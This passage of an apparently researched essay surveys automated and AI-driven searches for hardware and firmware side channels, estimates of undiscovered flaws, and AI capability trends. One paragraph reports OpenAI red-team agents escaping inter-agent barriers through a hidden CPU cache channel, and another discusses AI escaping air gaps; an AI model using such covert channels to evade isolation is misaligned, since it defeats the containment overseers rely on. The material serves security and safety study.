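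Divider state sampling, from 2023, was almost the same flaw as the 2026 one, but in whole-number division. If we define the mechanism as a divider keeping old results, the 2023 flaw was a new kind and the 2026 flaw is a variant of it. If we define it as a processor leaving one program's data where another can pick it up, both are variants of the data-sampling attacks of 2019. Under the broadest definition, every find since 2018 that involves discarded instructions is a variant of Spectre or Meltdown. The same automated finds therefore include more new kinds of leak under a narrow definition than under a broad one.

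The table uses a middle level, where a flaw counts as a new kind if an expert who knew all the earlier attacks would still need a new explanation for it.

| Search | What it covered | New finds | New kind or variant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canella's group, by hand, 2019 | Known Spectre and Meltdown attacks | 6 attacks | Variants |
| Transynther, 2020 | 3 Intel processors, 26 hours | Medusa | Variant |
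| Osiris, 2021 | 5 processors, over 500 hours | 4 side channels | 2 closer to variants, 2 unclear |
| Revizor, first tests | 2 Intel processors, up to 24 hours a test | New forms of two Spectre attacks | Variants |
| Revizor follow-ups | Intel and AMD processors | 2 speculative leaks and the 2023 divider flaw | Unclear |
| Zenbleed, 2023 | AMD processors | 1 flaw | New kind |
| Revizor across boundaries, 2025 | 6 processors, 88 machine-days | 4 leaks | 2 probably new kinds, 2 variants |
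| Reinforcement learning, 2025 | 2 Intel processors, 47 days of data | 8 triggers | Variants |
| Fuzzilicon, 2026 | Intel processors | 5 findings | Unclear |
| TREVEX, 2026 | 20 processor designs | 1 attack and 1 disputed flaw | Variants |

On this reading, automated search had found about three new kinds of leak by 2026, and possibly several more. That is a small share of its finds, but new kinds are rare however people look for them. The table leaves out any searches that found nothing.

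### What an oracle can't recognise

On its page for the testing tool Revizor, Microsoft defines a vulnerability as a violation of expectations about how the processor behaves. The tool therefore can't find a flaw in behaviour that its users expect or don't measure. Every automated search has this limit in some form, and more computing time doesn't remove it.

Osiris missed side channels that specialists already knew. Weber and colleagues list twelve, of which the design could in principle find five and the search reported two. Some of the others need several instructions in a step. Others produce timing differences that the tool ignored, because it excluded anything much below 100 clock cycles to keep out noise.

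A search that filters out noise can also filter out a leak. In 2021, Weber and colleagues repeated Osiris's measurements to overcome disturbances that included changes in the processor's power state and clock speed. The next year, another group's paper, Hertzbleed, showed that changes in clock speed can themselves reveal secret data. Treating these changes as noise was sensible at the time, since Weber's team was looking for something else, but it meant that running Osiris for longer would not have led to Hertzbleed.

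Comparing final results misses different flaws, because it detects only those that make the two versions give different answers. It found Zenbleed because the processor gave a wrong answer. A Spectre attack doesn't change the program's answer, so the test would pass. It would also pass if the same error appeared in both versions.

Revizor mostly monitors the data cache. It could still find the AMD timing leaks because a small difference in timing decided whether a later step reached the cache. It would have missed a timing leak that didn't affect the cache. Murali and colleagues point out that someone would have to write a new model by hand for Revizor to monitor another part of the processor.

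The 2025 tests also left out attacks in which one program trains the branch predictor to mislead another, so they could not have found interrupt injection, which Trujillo and Yan reported the following year. The team set this scope according to its priorities and could change it, but someone would have to think of doing so.

Researchers are also trying to automate the writing of contracts. At present, according to Oleksenko and colleagues, they start with official and unofficial documents about a chip, run Revizor, examine each violation and revise the contract to match. A 2026 project called malcos aims to synthesise leakage contracts automatically, which could save a lot of work and let researchers test more chips. But an accurate contract only describes what a processor leaks. If the processor has a flaw like Spectre, a contract fitted to its behaviour will include the flaw as normal,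 so someone still has to read the contract and identify it as a flaw.

People also have to judge the reports that a search produces. Murali and colleagues conclude that fuzzing shifts manual work more than it reduces it. People write fewer tests but spend more time building oracles and sorting results. Some results remain unexplained. During the 2025 campaign, Oleksenko and colleagues saw violations on a first-generation Zen processor that matched no known flaw. AMD could not reproduce them on a chip with the same design, microcode and operating system. The researchers had no explanation and no second machine that showed the violations, so they stopped investigating. Nobody has said publicly whether the violations came from a new kind of leak or from one faulty computer.

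## What AI models have found in hardware so far

In all the automated processor searches, people decided what counted as a leak and worked out what the results meant. A language model might take over both jobs, since it can read a manual, write a test program and interpret the measurements. But as of 5 December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an AI model discovering a new hardware leak.

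Around May 2026, the chip-design company Arteris similarly reported in *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* that two leading security models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, had found no processor side channel of the Spectre or Meltdown class, although Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in software. Arteris had no obvious motive to play down such finds, because it sells tools for checking the security of chip designs and an AI-found chip flaw would have helped its sales more than the lack of one.

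Since then, human teams have been credited with the main new processor attacks. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) credits researchers at CISPA and KU Leuven with showing in August that two commercial RISC-V designs are vulnerable to all the major forms of Spectre. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions a processor accepts. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, credits Branch Target Reuse to VUSec, the Amsterdam group behind the first Rowhammer fuzzer. We can't tell from these credits whether the researchers used AI models, for instance to write test programs.

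The lack of reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because finders usually give chipmakers time to respond before publishing. Horn's discovery of Spectre stayed secret for seven months, and AMD announced the Transient Scheduler Attacks 13 months after researchers reported them. Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, so a leak Mythos found in its first weeks could still be secret in December. Chipmakers can also run models on their own designs, and they have little reason to announce a flaw they fix before the chip goes on sale.

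AI agents have at least used a hardware leak. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes tests in which OpenAI's agents were asked to get around the barriers between them and did so by communicating through a processor's cache. Security researchers had already demonstrated this kind of covert channel.

### SCAgent: new ways to watch a phone

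The closest thing to an exception is SCAgent, a system that looks for leaks in the iPhone's operating system. Xu, Wang and colleagues built it for *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) to find out whether an ordinary app with no special permissions could tell what the phone's owner was doing in other apps.

SCAgent first identifies user actions that would be worth spying on. An agent taps through popular apps as a user would, and a language model picks out the actions that people would want to keep private, such as recording a pregnancy in a health app. The agent produced 1,433 candidate actions, and the researchers chose 18 of them for detailed tests.

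A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro by default, then reads the system's documentation and proposes measurements that might reveal such an action. The same model, in a separate role, rejects proposals that contradict the documentation or that an ordinary app couldn't carry out. SCAgent tests the remaining measurements and keeps those that identify the action at least twice as often as random guessing would. It also gives the proposing model the reasons earlier ideas failed, so the model can avoid the same mistakes in the next batch.

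Of 80 proposals, 39 passed. Thirty failed because the measurement revealed too little, ten assumed abilities that iPhone apps don't have while running in the background, and one was a duplicate. Older models did less well, with 34 proposals passing for GPT-4o and 19 for Grok 3.

By combining several of the accepted measurements, SCAgent correctly identified 98.1 percent of the time which of 100 apps had opened, and 96.7 percent of the time which of 100 websites the owner was visiting. When Xu and colleagues removed every measurement that earlier iPhone studies had reported, the scores fell only to 95.0 and 90.1 percent. The best earlier attack, which people had built with some help from keyword searches, had reached 94.1 and 93.7 percent. In a smaller test, the leaks were still present in a recent version of the operating system. The team reported them to Apple in January 2026.

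Whether these are new leaks depends on the definition. Xu and colleagues call a measurement new if no earlier iPhone study had reported that an ordinary app could exploit it. They acknowledge that the underlying effects, such as programs slowing each other down when they share part of the machine, were already known, so all 39 are variants rather than new kinds of leak. They are also all leaks through the operating system, because Xu and colleagues excluded attacks that directly observe the processor's internal state or use power or radio emissions. Someone who counts every new way of measuring a known effect as a new leak could still say that an AI model has found 39.

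SCAgent is a search in which a language model listed the candidates, as people had done in the air-gap research. Almost half of its proposals worked, whereas Osiris had to try billions of combinations to find four new side channels. This comparison overstates SCAgent's advantage, because many measurements on a phone vary with what its owner is doing and the threshold for success was low. In a choice among 100 apps, a measurement that was right 2 percent of the time would have passed.

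### uGen and ProcReverser: agents that test real processors

Two other projects applied language models directly to processors. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce two published attacks. It did not look for new leaks and found none. With reference material, the models succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of attempts at a basic form of Spectre and 70 to 80 percent of attempts at Prime+Probe, a cache attack from 2006. Without it, the best model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at Spectre, and no model succeeded at Prime+Probe. The models date from May 2024 to July 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

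*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, released in November 2026) comes closer to discovery. It gave agents access to a processor and asked them 26 questions about its hidden design, which they had to answer from measurements. The questions covered how the processor guesses, how far it runs ahead and how its caches behave. The answers help a specialist judge which forms of Spectre might work on the chip and which defences are likely to stop them.

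Five agents share the work, all using the language model GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. One designs an experiment and another reviews the plan. A third writes the program and sends it to the processor, a fourth diagnoses failures, and a fifth interprets the results. The fifth agent tended to accept the first explanation that fitted, so Lyu and colleagues added a check on the evidence. Before each experiment, the agents must write down the competing explanations and what each one predicts. Ordinary software then compares the raw measurements with those predictions and sends the agents back to work if the measurements don't distinguish between the explanations.

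The check mattered when the agents had to find out whether a simulated processor was fetching data before programs asked for it. Reading data in order took 6.91 clock cycles per item, while reading it in shuffled order took 15.78. Without the check, the agents repeated this comparison in three more rounds, saw the same gap each time and wrongly concluded that the processor was fetching ahead, although that feature was switched off. With the check on, the software flagged that the agents had skipped another measurement they had planned, of whether data that no program had requested was already in the cache. It almost never was, and the agents then gave the right answer.

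Lyu and colleagues scored only the questions for which they had independent answers. The agents attempted each of these questions five times. On the XuanTie C910, a commercial RISC-V chip, they were right in 65 of 80 attempts (81.3 percent) and answered 15 of the 16 questions correctly at least once. On a simulated processor, they were right in 83 of 100 attempts and answered all 20 questions correctly at least once.

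| Set-up | Right on the C910 | Right on the simulated processor | Average program runs per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.5% | 18.0% | 75 |
| One agent with the evidence check | 22.5% | 25.0% | 48 |
| Five agents | 68.8% | 72.0% | 40 |
| Five agents with the evidence check | 81.3% | 83.0% | 23 |

Every row uses the same language model, so the improvement comes from how the researchers organised the work. The five agents processed about four times as much text as the single agent but needed far fewer runs on the processor.

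The agents failed in all five attempts to measure how far the C910 runs ahead on a wrong guess. On another commercial chip, the SiFive P550, they answered 23 of the 26 questions and left three open for lack of evidence. Lyu and colleagues did not score those answers. They tested only RISC-V designs, so we don't know how well the method works on Intel, AMD or Arm processors.

ProcReverser found no new leak. The CISPA and KU Leuven researchers had already demonstrated Spectre on the C910 and the P550 in August, and Lyu and colleagues used that team's measurements to grade some of the agents' answers. The project automates reverse engineering, which took a lot of work in earlier projects such as TRRespass and Horn's demonstration of Spectre.

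People still wrote the 26 questions, basing them on the conditions that known Spectre attacks need. An agent can correctly count how many return addresses a processor remembers without asking whether remembering them is dangerous. Mike Hamburg's question about whether a familiar feature was dangerous led Kocher's group to Spectre.

### Finds in firmware and cryptography

AI models have done much better outside hardware. Arteris reports that Mythos found 271 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews. Millions of automated tests had missed the OpenBSD error.

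In 2026 AI models also found a serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use as the basis of their start-up firmware, known as UEFI. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw dates from April 2008 and was in the part that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 using a system, built on its Gemini models, that cross-checks possible flaws and removes duplicates before an engineer sees them. An unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in early September. The project that maintains EDK II published a warning in October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity. Engineers in Google's laboratory used the flaw to start a machine with an unapproved operating system, which the Secure Boot feature should have prevented.

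This flaw is an ordinary programming error in the firmware, the software that comes with the machine, rather than a flaw in the hardware. The code sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but miscalculates a length, so the data can overflow into adjacent memory. The processor ran the code correctly, and nothing leaked through timing, power or radio waves. The error would be just as dangerous on a processor with no side channels, whereas Spectre can leak data even from a program with no errors. Correcting the code removes the flaw, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

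The find makes one of Arteris' observations out of date. The company had listed UEFI firmware, along with processor side channels, among the areas where the leading models had found nothing. Firmware was arguably the easiest item on that list for a language model, because EDK II's source code is public. Anthropic's model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools.

Two companies found the same flaw within about four months, which suggests that by 2026 any strong model with a reason to read that code could have found it. The flaw lasted so long mostly because few people were looking. Nobody had been responsible for that part of EDK II since mid-2023, even though nine other flaws in it were published in January 2024. Processors were similarly neglected before 2018.

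The results in cryptography are harder to explain as careful reading. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced improved attacks on two algorithms, HAWK and AES, which the company's researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full version's safety margin.

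Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that Claude took 60 hours to halve HAWK's key strength and also improved attacks on reduced AES by a factor of 200 to 800. Each discovery cost about $100,000, and neither affects any system in use. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. If that is the measure here, an attack that once needed 2¹²⁸ steps would now need about 2⁶⁴.

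The flaws Mythos had found earlier in encryption software were mistakes programmers had made in using sound algorithms. The HAWK and AES results concern the mathematics of the algorithms, which specialists had studied for years. They are evidence that language models can do more than recognise bugs like those they have seen before. They also resemble the mathematical part of Kocher's work on timing and power, but Kocher first had to suspect that a physical effect mattered, whereas the description of HAWK or AES contains everything needed to attack it.

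### Does success with software carry over to hardware?

Sceptics can point out that all these successes involved material the model could read. Outsiders can't read the design of a modern Intel or AMD processor, and models have had few published designs to learn from. Arteris counts 3.1 million packages in npm, a large collection of open-source software, but fewer than 900 designs in OpenCores, an archive of open hardware.

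Hidden designs matter less if the important facts are public, as they were in Intel's manuals before Spectre and in patents before the academic studies of Rowhammer and RowPress. Arteris expects AI models to have an advantage here, because a model can process every published paper, patent and list of known chip errors, which no researcher has time to do. A model might also overcome the division of expertise that Kocher blamed for earlier delays, since it can combine some knowledge of algorithms, software and circuits. However, models have had access to much of this literature for some time, and nobody has publicly reported a new hardware leak found by reading alone.

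Noise is a more serious obstacle, because a leak may show up only as a small change in timing that has other possible causes. People can miss a leak too, as Fogh did with Meltdown. ProcReverser's agents misread a timing gap, as a hurried researcher might, and the evidence check corrected them. That is encouraging, but the check only compares explanations the agents have already written down. If the true cause is an effect nobody has thought of, the check can at most report that none of them fits.

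Testing hardware is also slow. A company can run thousands of copies of a program at once, but tests of a chip have to run on that chip, one after another and at its own speed. Oleksenko and colleagues needed 88 machine-days to find four leaks. Agents can make up for some of this slowness by choosing their experiments well, as ProcReverser's agents did when they reached better answers with a third as many runs. A well-funded laboratory can also buy more machines, so slow tests make a search more expensive but don't rule it out.

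How much equipment a search needs depends on the kind of leak. An agent can look for a timing leak with only remote access to a computer, and ProcReverser's agents worked through an ordinary network connection to a development board. Researchers found Spectre, Meltdown and Zenbleed with software running on standard processors. Leaks through power, sound, light or radio need an instrument and someone to set it up, and the first detailed studies of Rowhammer and RowPress depended on specially built test rigs. Arteris suggests that agents could generate and run huge numbers of attack experiments in parallel, but this would help only where software alone can make the measurement.

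One respondent in the online discussion expected this work to be fairly easy to automate, and could now cite agents that design experiments and infer hidden structure. The other thought it required reasoning from first principles, and could object that people told those agents what to look for. The HAWK result weakens that objection by showing that a model can do original technical reasoning, but doesn't refute it, because nobody has yet shown a model noticing by itself that a familiar feature of a processor is a security problem.

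### Why past discoveries make poor tests

Asking a model to rediscover Spectre would mostly test recall, because every current model was trained on descriptions of it. Changing the names or building the flaw into an imaginary processor doesn't fully solve this problem, because disbelief was the main obstacle for the original finders, and training data written since 2018 already states that discarded instructions leave traces.

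The same problem affects ProcReverser's score on the C910. The chip's design, its manual and the measurements from the August study are all public. Lyu and colleagues kept the answers from the agents during the tests, but the language model may have read some of them in training, a possibility they don't discuss. The single agent used the same model and was right only 17.5 percent of the time, which is some evidence that ProcReverser's score did not come mostly from memory.

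The simulated processor is a better test because the researchers chose its settings and hid them. A model's training data may have included the simulator's public source code, but it can't have included settings chosen later. In one experiment, the researchers set up one version that could remember 8 return addresses and another that could remember 16. The agents measured 7.65 and 15.75, and concluded that the sizes were 8 and 16.

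A fair test of discovery could extend this idea from hidden settings to hidden flaws. The testers would build flaws into simulated processors, including some that work in ways no published paper describes, without telling the agents which part to suspect. Some processors should have no deliberate flaw, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by always reporting a leak. The testers should also give a random fuzzer and a human specialist the same processors and budget, to show how much the agents add.

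A simulated processor reproduces only the effects that its programmers included, and better test design can't remove that limitation. An agent can't discover anything like Hertzbleed in a simulator that models instructions, predictors and caches but not heat or power, or anything like RowPress in a simulated memory whose cells don't interfere with each other. Somebody also has to invent each hidden flaw, so the test shows whether an agent can find the kinds of flaw that people can imagine.

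Testers could also use real flaws that became public after a model's training ended. Rowhammer and Spectre came out too early for this, but the attacks of 2026 are recent enough. Training data that ended that spring can't cover Branch Target Reuse, or the interrupt injection attack that Bada (2026) reported in August in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*. The testers would have to cut the model off from the internet and give it software from before the fixes, since a patch can reveal a flaw, as the Graz team found in 2017. Both attacks are variants of Spectre, however, so success would show only that a model can find variants. The test would also stop working for newer models whose training data covers the attacks.

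The most realistic test is to give AI agents new commercial chips and ask the manufacturers to confirm any leaks the agents report. A confirmed new kind of leak would show that AI models can find one, but a failure would be much harder to interpret because nobody knows how many leaks those chips contain.

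## How many leaks are left, and how fast could they be found?

Nobody knows how many leaks a commercial chip contains, so specialists disagree about what more searching would find. Some expect many unknown effects, because the known ones went unnoticed for years and every new chip adds parts that nobody has examined. Others think engineers already largely understand the physics and that most of the remaining leaks are variants of known ones.

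### Two expectations

When Spectre became public, Kocher expected many more discoveries, and he blamed the standard way of designing fast processors. If he is right, leaks won't run out as long as makers design chips for speed. The ColumnDisturb team, which deliberately looks for unknown disturbance effects, seems to expect much the same for memory.

Some writers on AI risk go further. In an online discussion, one thought it nearly impossible for people to build a complicated system that could withstand a superintelligent attacker. An attack may combine steps that look harmless on their own, such as changing a hard drive's speed and placing a microphone near it. Another writer pointed out that chipmakers use mathematical proof mainly to check digital logic, which leaves out physical effects like Rowhammer.

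An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes the broadest form of this argument, which compares people to a chimpanzee that feels safe up a tree because it can't imagine ladders or helicopters. The episode attributes the comparison to speculators, while more sober thinkers say that feats such as escaping across an air gap may be physically impossible. The air-gap research suggests that both are partly wrong. Data can cross an air gap, but every channel in that research needed a nearby receiver already listening for the signal. A cleverer attacker might find a better signal but would still need the receiver.

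One commenter in these online discussions bluntly defends the opposite expectation. He wrote that dozens of hardware vulnerabilities exist mainly to pad researchers' publication lists, and that nearly all are remixes of an earlier attack, adapted to hardware with newer defences. He added that a Rowhammer attacker has to know the target's exact hardware and software and run a program on it without interruption for minutes or even days. These are good reasons to doubt that most such attacks threaten ordinary users, but they aren't evidence of how many flaws exist. His claim about remixes is better supported, since most of what automated searches have found in processors is variants.

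The view that the physics is already known fits fairly well for signals that leave a machine, since the channels Guri's group has found after 2021 reuse the same few media as its earlier ones. The view fits badly for memory, where researchers published Rowhammer in 2014, RowPress in 2023 and ColumnDisturb in 2025, even though makers had watched for disturbance errors since the first commercial DRAM chip. For processors, knowing the physics doesn't help much, because leaks like Spectre come from design choices, and designers make new choices with every generation.

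### How long the known flaws lasted

| Case | In use since | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak in RSA software | Late 1970s | 1995 | Over 15 years |
| Meltdown | 1995 | 2018 | 22 years |
| Rowhammer | 2010 at the latest | 2014 | At least 4 years |
| Leftover data in AMD's fractional divider | 2017 | 2026 | 9 years |
| Zenbleed | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | 2022 at the latest | 2025 | About 3 years or more |
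| EDK II firmware flaw, for comparison | 2008 | 2026 | 18 years |

The delays look shorter for newer chips partly because those chips haven't been around as long. A flaw in a processor that went on sale in 2019 can't yet have gone unnoticed for 20 years. The flaws with the longest delays may also be missing from the table because nobody has found them.

Flaws in open-source software also last for years, about four on average, ranging from about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. A delay like Zenbleed's is therefore ordinary. Meltdown took unusually long to find, in large part because few people were looking before 2018.

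### Estimating what nobody has found

If two teams search for flaws independently, we can estimate the total number of flaws from the share of one team's findings that the other team also found. Ecologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond the same way. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first team finds a flaws, the second finds b, and c are on both lists. The first team has then found a share c/b of the second team's flaws. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, it should have found about the same share of all N flaws, so a/N ≈ c/b. Rearranging gives the total:

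N ≈ a × b / c

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, a second finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws, so its 20 are probably about a third of the total, which would be about 60 (20 × 15 / 5). Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

The estimate comes out too low if the teams search in similar ways. If both use a fuzzer that monitors the data cache, both will tend to find the flaws that affect the cache and miss the others. The overlap might then be 10 instead of 5. The formula would give a total of 30, and since the teams have found 25 different flaws, only 5 would seem to be left. The chip actually has 60 flaws, so 35 are undiscovered. If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate comes out too high because their findings overlap less.

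Published results from two processor searches allow a rough calculation of this kind, though neither team made one. Specialists already knew of twelve side channels when Osiris reported six, two of which were among the twelve. That gives an estimated total of 12 × 6 / 2 = 36. But Osiris could have found only five of the twelve, and counting only those gives 5 × 6 / 2 = 15, with nine found and six left. Neither estimate is reliable, because only two side channels were in both sets. If Osiris had rediscovered one more of the twelve, the first estimate would have dropped to 28.

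The same formula implies that the 2025 tests with Revizor left no leaks undiscovered. Revizor found ten, including all six known leaks within its reach, so the estimated total is 6 × 10 / 6 = 10. But Oleksenko's team had built the test conditions around known leaks, which made a complete overlap likely. Interrupt injection, which other researchers reported the next year, lay outside those conditions. Comparing two searches can at best estimate how many flaws similar searches could still find, and there seems to be no defensible figure for all undiscovered hardware leaks.

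Security also differs from ecology because people remove what they find. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software* compared fixing a reported flaw to keeping the frog, which leaves fewer in the pond for the second catch. Fixing flaws therefore lowers the overlap between the two searches if the second team searches after the fix. A report may also draw attention to the same code and lead people to more flaws there, in which case the two searches are no longer independent.

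I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published a related rule in 1953. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next find will be new:

chance that the next find is new ≈ flaws found exactly once / all finds, including repeats

If a fuzzer has reported 200 leaks and 10 flaws appear only once among them, the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is 10/200, or 5 percent. This is because, if common flaws were still missing, many of the flaws already found would have turned up only once. The rule works only if somebody counts the duplicates and the search continues in the same way. It also doesn't estimate how many flaws are left. A chip could have a thousand undiscovered flaws so rare that, together, they account for less than 1 percent of future reports.

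### How often people find the same flaw

Systematic measurements of independent rediscovery seem to exist only for software, and the two main ones disagree. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7 percent of the flaws in its data were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. Earlier research had put the rate between 1 and 9 percent. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

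These are revised figures. Naked Security reported on the first version, which covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that people had rediscovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. In a single year, people rediscovered 6 percent of the Android flaws at least three times.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, reached a lower figure from a very different source. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, they had access to 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. They checked which flaws had since become public. From this they estimated a 5.7 percent chance per year that somebody else would find and disclose a given flaw, CyberScoop reported.

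Part of the disagreement comes from the units, since at a constant 5.7 percent a year, other people would have found and disclosed about a third of the flaws after seven years. The flaws also differ. Many people examine a popular browser with similar tools and for the same rewards, so they often report the same flaws. A private group has reason to look for flaws that others will miss, because its exploits stop working once the maker fixes the flaw. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't count rediscoveries that the finders kept secret, so the true rate in their sample is probably higher than 5.7 percent.

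A low rediscovery rate alone can't tell us how many leaks a faster search would find. In their slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon and her fellow speakers suggested that a low rate could mean flaws are so dense that two searchers rarely pick the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. A faster search would soon produce a long list of hardware leaks if they are dense, but might produce very few if they are hard to find.

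A falling rate of discovery would be better evidence that the supply is running out. Eric Rescorla looked for such a decline in software in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, but his data could not rule out a constant rate. In 35 public bug bounty programmes, the chance of finding another flaw did fall with each discovery, and it fell faster than the payments rose. One reader of Schneier on Security had seen a steady flow of security fixes in a project, but almost all of them were in newly released code. If chips are similar, researchers could exhaust the flaws in old designs and still find flaws at the same rate in new ones.

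For hardware we have only individual cases of independent discovery. In 2017 two teams found Spectre independently. In 2026 two teams working separately announced on the same day that they had used Rowhammer errors on NVIDIA graphics cards to take over the whole computer (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). We can't calculate a rate from these cases, partly because a team that finds something second may never publish it.

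Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for flaws found with AI. It could well be higher than the older figures, because many people use the same few models, which probably find and miss similar flaws. Google and Anthropic used different models and found the same firmware flaw within about four months of each other. If that is typical, anyone who finds a leak with AI should expect others to find it soon.

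### Why each new flaw costs more

Adding machines to a search is much better for finding the same flaws sooner than for finding additional ones. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this with more than four years of processor time and almost 300 open-source programs. A fuzzer running on twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time. They calculate that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in nearly six hours. But each doubling adds only about the same number of further flaws, so the number of machines needed grows exponentially with each further flaw.

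Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. Suppose it then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five serious flaws. After the company fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

The reason is that flaws differ enormously in how rarely a random test reveals them. Let pᵢ be the chance that one test reveals flaw i. The chance of still having missed it after n tests is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of flaws found is the sum over all flaws:

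expected finds after n tests = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A flaw that one test in a thousand reveals usually turns up within a few thousand tests, while a one-in-a-million flaw takes a few million. If each tenfold step in rarity contains about the same number of flaws, each tenfold increase in tests will find only about as many new flaws as the previous one did.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results for hundreds of machines by rescaling the times from ordinary runs, rather than by running the machines together. They made the optimistic assumption that machines can share their progress without delay, so real runs would need more machine time. The pattern had exceptions. On the network program Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. On another program, libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up during a longer run and then settled into a new steady phase. Other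 research on software fits the general pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a week-long experiment in which the amount of code a fuzzer had reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

The explanation assumes only that the tests are random and that some flaws are much rarer than others, so it probably applies to processor fuzzing as well. The 2025 Revizor tests found four new leaks in 88 machine-days. Suppose, for illustration, that each further leak doubles the total effort. Finding ten more would then take about 90,000 machine-days, or three months on a thousand machines, and finding twenty more would take the same machines about 250 years.

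These figures apply only if the searchers never improve the fuzzer. Blacksmith's developers improved theirs by learning which features of an attack to vary, and it then succeeded on nearly three times as many memory modules.

### Would AI make the search faster or wider?

In Böhme and Falk's formula, an AI system that only runs more tests increases n, so it still needs more and more tests to find each new leak. One that chooses better tests increases pᵢ, as Blacksmith's developers did. There is already some evidence that AI systems can do this, since almost half of SCAgent's proposals worked and ProcReverser's agents needed fewer runs when they planned their experiments better.

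For some flaws pᵢ is zero, because the fuzzer never generates the right program or its test oracle doesn't recognise the leak. Finding these flaws requires a different search. An AI agent might write a new oracle or follow up odd results. People have time to investigate only a few oddities like the unexplained violations on an old AMD chip, or the cache change that led to the Osiris project's most useful attack, but agents could perhaps investigate thousands. Some discoveries that have so far depended on luck could then be made by search, but this requires agents to tell an interesting oddity from a faulty computer, and nobody has shown that they can.

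The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, published by METR, which evaluates them. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR published new figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

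The project that broke the Rowhammer protections in DDR4 memory took two years, or about 4,000 working hours for one person. If METR's trend continued and applied to hardware, models would be able to complete a task of that length about two years from now. Applying the trend to hardware is a big assumption, because METR's tasks are largely software, where an agent can rerun a failed program at once, without waiting for a chip or setting up an instrument.

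The trend has held up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever he assumed. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the two-year forecast by only about four months. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early progress on short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on long ones.

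Results on everyday work are less impressive. Faisal cites the writer Ramez Naam, who analyzed internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI and estimated that models could do real-world tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI with 80 percent success. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high. By his account, the gap had roughly tripled since June, so performance on real work was not just following METR's curve with a delay.

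Judgement is another weak point for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated one model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

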